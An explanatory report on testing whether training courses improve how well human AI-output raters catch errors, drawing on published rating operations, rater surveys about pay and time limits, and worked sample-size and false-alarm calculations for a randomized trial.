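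AI use may not have caused the overestimation. In the second experiment, people who worked without ChatGPT solved 9.7 problems and thought they had solved 13.6, an overestimate of 3.9. People who used ChatGPT overestimated by almost the same amount. Fernandes and colleagues studied people solving problems rather than judging answers, and didn't measure how long anyone had worked with AI.

The study therefore can't show that long-serving raters become overconfident, but it is a reason not to rely on what raters think of their own skill. If an operation audited its senior raters less often because they know a lot about AI and seldom say they are unsure, those raters would be the least likely to find out that a cue had stopped working or that they had begun to approve too many outputs.

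## Testing a training programme in a working rating operation

A rating operation can test its training course by giving it to a random half of its raters, then comparing how many errors each half catches in normal work. This is more direct than relying on raters' confidence or a published experiment, neither of which can show whether the operation's own course works. The trial has to fit the way raters work, which outsiders know about from a few research papers, leaked documents and raters' accounts.

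### What developers have published about raters

OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT gives an early and fairly detailed account of a rating operation. The company hired about 40 contractors and chose them mainly for how often they agreed with its researchers on which texts were sensitive and which answers were better. Once at work, they agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. OpenAI told them to put helpfulness first when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same rater could therefore reasonably have excused a small factual mistake when producing training data and penalised it in the final evaluations.

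*MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained people to rate chatbot answers in 47 language varieties. Raters scored answers from 1 to 5 for fluency, tone, fit with local culture, or factual accuracy in the local context. An outside vendor supplied raters for every variety, and Meta also hired one expert for each of 43 languages.

| | Vendor's raters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
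| Entry | Language certification by the vendor | Screening and a 30-minute language interview |
| Preparation | Video, written clarifications and practice quizzes | Live sessions with the researchers, recordings and written guidelines |
| Tests | Quiz on the guidelines, then practice tests | Practice tests |
| Pass mark on practice tests | 80% | 80%, with retraining for those below it |
| Question sessions | One a week | Two or three a week |

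The experts also rated some of the same answers as the vendor's raters, and Meta used the experts' ratings to find mistakes in the vendor's. The description of these checks gives no accuracy figures for either group, so it doesn't show how much closely trained raters differ from ordinary ones. Even with figures, the comparison wouldn't isolate the effect of training, because Meta selected the two groups differently and treated the experts' ratings as correct.

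Whitehouse and colleagues report how often two raters' scores for the same answer were within one point of each other. This rose from 75% in a pilot to 80% in the full project, but for factual accuracy it was 78% both times. Between the two, the researchers improved the prompts, the guidelines and the rating software, and went from five languages to 47, so the figures are little evidence of the effect of any single change. Raters who agree may also be missing the same errors. The guidelines may not have helped raters catch confident errors, because the short label for a factual score of 4 is "Sounds accurate and relevant". The detailed criteria require the claims to be accurate, but a hurried rater might read only the label.

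The best source on more recent practice is a leak reported by Cox (2026) in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*. Cox reports that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies. They summarise what the user wanted, then critique several versions of the reply and score them from 1 to 7, according to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*. But they flag only obvious factual mistakes, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, so OpenAI presumably has other people or systems check facts. Training these reviewers to find subtle errors would do little good unless their task changed too.

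Some of the work now involves writing material rather than scoring answers. The Chinese report *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 凤凰网, 2026) describes a project in which hundreds of people wrote example questions, ideal answers and detailed criteria for what made an answer ideal. Each task took hours. Such an operation could test reviewers by planting errors in the criteria, since one wrong criterion could affect the scores of many answers.

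None of these accounts reports how many errors working raters catch, how often they flag correct answers, or whether training changed either number.

### What raters say about their work

Raters describe working conditions in which even a good course might make little difference. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a 2025 survey of 160 US data workers by the advocacy group TechEquity and AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company. The workers' median wage was $15 an hour. Of the 69% who had an estimated time for each task, more than half said it was often too short to do the task accurately. Only 14% thought their employer had made the requirements for staying in good standing completely clear, and 15% called their training highly effective.

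The organisers recruited people through social media and worker networks, so the survey may over-represent unhappy workers. Some respondents also did other work, such as moderating social media. The headline figure of 87% who regularly receive tasks they haven't been trained for includes people who said this happened as rarely as once a month, but 46% said it happened at least several times a week.

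Time limits can affect pay as well as accuracy. One worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that they had five paid minutes to check a video that might last three hours, and that any extra time was unpaid. Better-qualified raters report similar problems. A communications expert quoted in Bianet's *Humans in the machine* said that a leading AI lab sharply cut the time for each task, and that she and her colleagues weren't paid for tasks that ran over.

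Raters also judge answers about subjects they don't know. In 2023, Google contractors told Bloomberg that they assessed answers on medication doses and state laws without specific expertise. OSnews quotes Bloomberg's report as saying some deadlines were as short as three minutes. Google used to tell raters to skip prompts that needed expertise they lacked, such as coding or maths, Android Authority reported. In late 2024, it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood, according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity. A rater who does this may approve an answer whose only error is in a part they didn't understand.

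Higher pay doesn't necessarily bring clearer instructions. Project Lily reportedly pays over $50 an hour, but one of its reviewers complained that the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves, according to Tom's Hardware.

The course may be unpaid, as it was for 26% of the workers in the survey. A former rater who wrote about the job for The Spinoff gave up during another unpaid training session, when they could no longer even read the instructions. The results of testing an unpaid course would depend partly on who could afford to finish it.

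### How studies differ from the workplace

Studies of error detection usually differ from paid rating work in several ways at once.

| | Many studies | Many rating operations | Likely effect on the hit rate at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of outputs that are wrong | Up to half, sometimes all | Often much smaller | Lower |
| Time per output | Three to 50 minutes | A target of a few minutes | Lower if the target is shorter than in the study |
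| Pay | Sometimes a bonus for correct verdicts | By the hour or task, sometimes nothing for extra time | Lower, unless fear of losing the job makes raters more careful |
| Difficult items | Some studies let people decline them | Some operations discourage it | Lower |
| Planted errors | People usually expect to find errors | Raters may know that some items are tests | Lower, except on items they recognise as tests |

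Rarer errors should lower both hits and false alarms, but the effects of the other differences are harder to predict. McAleese and colleagues' contractors spent about 50 minutes on each code review and could decline tasks, while the translation raters who spent 34 seconds on a segment had less time than many working raters do. Letting people decline tasks also inflates a study's hit rate if they turn down items whose errors they would have missed.

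Tests can affect raters' behaviour too. One worker at Telus, a company that supplies raters, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the company scores raters each week on quality-control tasks. If these tasks look different from ordinary ones, raters may work more carefully on them, and the operation will overestimate how many errors raters catch in ordinary work.

These conditions may change how much a course helps, as well as how many errors raters catch without it. Lessons in looking up sources may be useless to someone with three minutes per answer but valuable to someone with ten. An operation therefore has to measure the gain under its own time limits and pay, because it can't estimate it by taking a study's result and subtracting a bit for worse conditions.

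### Running the trial

The operation should start with raters whose job includes checking whether answers are correct. It can assign them at random to the course or a control task, separately within each language and subject so that the groups begin with a similar mix. The control task, such as a session on tone and formatting, should last as long as the course and pay the same, but teach nothing about finding errors. Without a control task, the trained raters might do better just because they had a break from the queue or felt that someone was paying attention to their work.

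Raters on one project often share a chat channel, so trained raters may share what they learned with the control group, which would make the course look less useful than it is. Assigning whole teams to the course or the control task limits this, but the trial then needs more raters because people in the same team tend to be similar.

The rating guidelines should stay the same throughout the test. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) gives similar advice for testing AI judges and cites an audit of AI systems that write medical notes. When the auditors changed only the judge's instructions, the share of suspected errors it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Human raters may react less strongly to new instructions, but new guidelines could still have more effect than the course. If a change can't wait, both groups should receive it on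 the same day.

The operation then mixes planted errors into both groups' ordinary queues, along with answers that fact-checkers have confirmed as correct. Raters should know that some items are tests, but not which ones, and both groups should get the same explanation. The operation must also keep verdicts on planted errors out of its model training data, because model training could otherwise reinforce the errors that raters approved.

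About half of the planted errors should be kinds the course didn't cover. If it taught raters to check dates and citations, the test could also include missing safety warnings and conclusions that don't follow from the evidence. Omissions may be particularly hard to catch. In research that Abou Mrad and colleagues describe, AI judges detected added or altered facts well but did little better than chance at detecting removed ones.

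Some answers should also come from a newer model than the one used in the course, and experts should look for its natural errors. Raters who have learned to check claims should still catch these errors, but those who have only learned the old model's habits may miss them.

Scorers have to decide whether a rater's flag refers to the planted error or to something else in the answer. They shouldn't know who took the course or see anyone else's verdict first. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend similar precautions, and cite a mammography study in which incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists. Scorers should also have the source or test that proves each planted error. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite another study in which three urologists applied the same guidelines to the same consultations but often disagreed about which of an AI auditor's flags were meaningful.

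A first test in the week after the course shows what raters learned, and a second about six weeks later shows what they still use. The second test needs new items, because the old ones are no longer an independent test of the course if staff have used the first results to revise it.

Many raters may have left by then. The median respondent in AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey had been with their employer for a year, and 31% had been suspended at some point. The woman at the centre of 凤凰网's report had worked on her project for two days when it suddenly stopped. The operation should report how many raters left each group. If weak raters are more likely to leave after the course than after the control task, the trained group's average will rise even if no one has improved.

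Some raters don't make their own judgements. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* describes OpenAI contractors who lost their work for using AI on it, and quotes a contractor for several AI firms who sometimes chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst. An operation could exclude such raters from the results, but only under a rule set in advance and applied by someone who doesn't know who took the course. Everyone else should count in the group they were assigned to, even if they skipped part of the course.

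### How many raters the trial needs

Suppose that untrained raters catch 40% of wrong outputs and that the operation would consider the course worthwhile if it raised this to 50%. If every judgement were independent, the number of wrong outputs that each group would have to judge is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.4 and p₂ is 0.5. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference when none exists to 5%. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a true rise of this size (its power). The trial needs about 385 judgements per group.

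But judgements by the same rater aren't independent. A careful rater catches many errors and a careless one few, so 20 judgements from one person reveal less about the course than one judgement from each of 20 people. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how much judgements by the same rater resemble each other, from 0 if they are no more alike than judgements by different raters to 1 if they are all the same. With m judgements from each rater, the required number grows by the design effect:

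Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

If each rater judges 20 wrong outputs and the ICC is 0.1, the design effect is 2.9. Each group then needs about 1,117 judgements, or 56 raters. The table shows how many raters per group the trial needs under other assumptions.

| Wrong outputs per rater | ICC of 0.05 | ICC of 0.1 | ICC of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56 | 74 | 108 |
| 20 | 38 | 56 | 93 |
| 40 | 29 | 48 | 85 |

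At an ICC of 0.1, doubling the wrong outputs per rater from 20 to 40 reduces the number of raters needed per group by only eight, and no number of extra outputs could bring it below 39. Recruiting more raters usually helps more than adding outputs. The ICC is a guess until the operation has data, so the operation should estimate it from past quality checks or a small pilot.

The operation also has to use the same 20 wrong outputs for every question it wants the trial to answer. If ten contain familiar kinds of error and ten contain new kinds, a trial with 56 raters per group is too small to detect a ten-point gain on the new kinds alone, which would take 74 per group.

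Raters should not all see the same 20 errors, because the result might then depend on a few that happened to suit the course. If each rater's 20 errors come from a pool of 200, about 11 of the 112 raters would judge each error.

Testing every rater before the course as well as after it could reduce the number of raters needed, because the analysis could allow for each person's initial skill. If raters' relative skill stayed the same, a first test with 20 wrong outputs would cut the number from 56 to about 30 per group. In practice, relative skill changes somewhat, so the reduction would be smaller, and the extra test might itself make raters more alert.

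Random choices and dropouts also increase the number of raters needed. If a tenth of the raters in each group chose at random, a true gain of ten points among the rest would appear as nine points across the group, and the trial would need about 69 raters per group. If a fifth of the raters also left before the second test, the trial would have to start with about 87 per group.

Each rater could finish the test in a little over a week. If one output in 20 contains a planted error, a rater must judge 400 outputs to see 20 planted errors. At five minutes per output, that takes 33 hours, and AWU-CWA and TechEquity's respondents are typically paid for 29 hours a week. But if 5% of the model's answers are already wrong, the planted errors nearly double the share of wrong answers, which may make raters more suspicious. Spreading the 20 planted errors over 1,000 outputs raises the share to only about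 7%, though the test then takes almost three weeks.

### Results that would mislead

Suppose the trial finds the hoped-for rise in the share of errors caught, from 40% to 50%. If the false alarm rate also rose from 10% to 16%, d′ would be 0.99 for the trained raters and 1.03 for the others, much as with the hypothetical warning course described earlier. In 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, the trained raters would catch five more errors and flag 57 more correct answers.

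A smaller rise in false alarms could also outweigh the benefit, and the trial might not detect it. If false alarms rose from 10% to 12%, trained raters would flag 19 more correct answers for every five extra errors they caught. To detect this change, each group would need about 3,840 independent judgements of correct answers. At an ICC of 0.1, each group would need at least 384 raters, however many answers each one judged. The operation should therefore report the range of false alarm rates that fits its data, and not treat "no significant difference" as proof that the course did no harm.

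Time can be misleading in another way. Suppose again that 5% of outputs are wrong. False alarms don't change, but trained raters take six minutes per output and the others take four.

| In 100 hours of work | Control group | Trained group |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs judged | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| Wrong outputs among them | 75 | 50 |
| Hit rate | 40% | 50% |
| Errors caught | 30 | 25 |

If the operation has a fixed set of outputs to rate, the trained raters will find more of the errors but take 50% more paid time. If it has a fixed budget and more outputs than it can rate, the untrained raters will catch more errors. The extra two minutes per output might explain the whole gain. To test this, the operation could add a third group that receives the control task and has six minutes per output. If that group also catches 50% of the errors, the operation should pay for more time and drop the course.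 If managers later restore the four-minute limit, they may lose the gain, whether it came from the course or the extra time.

Skipping items could raise the hit rate by the same ten points without raters catching any more errors. A rater who judges 20 answers with planted errors and catches eight has a hit rate of 40%. If a course on recognising the limits of one's knowledge leads the rater to skip four of the 12 they would have missed, they catch eight out of 16, or 50%. Skipping may be the right choice if a specialist then judges those four answers. But the trial should count them as errors the rater didn't catch, and report separately how many the specialist found.
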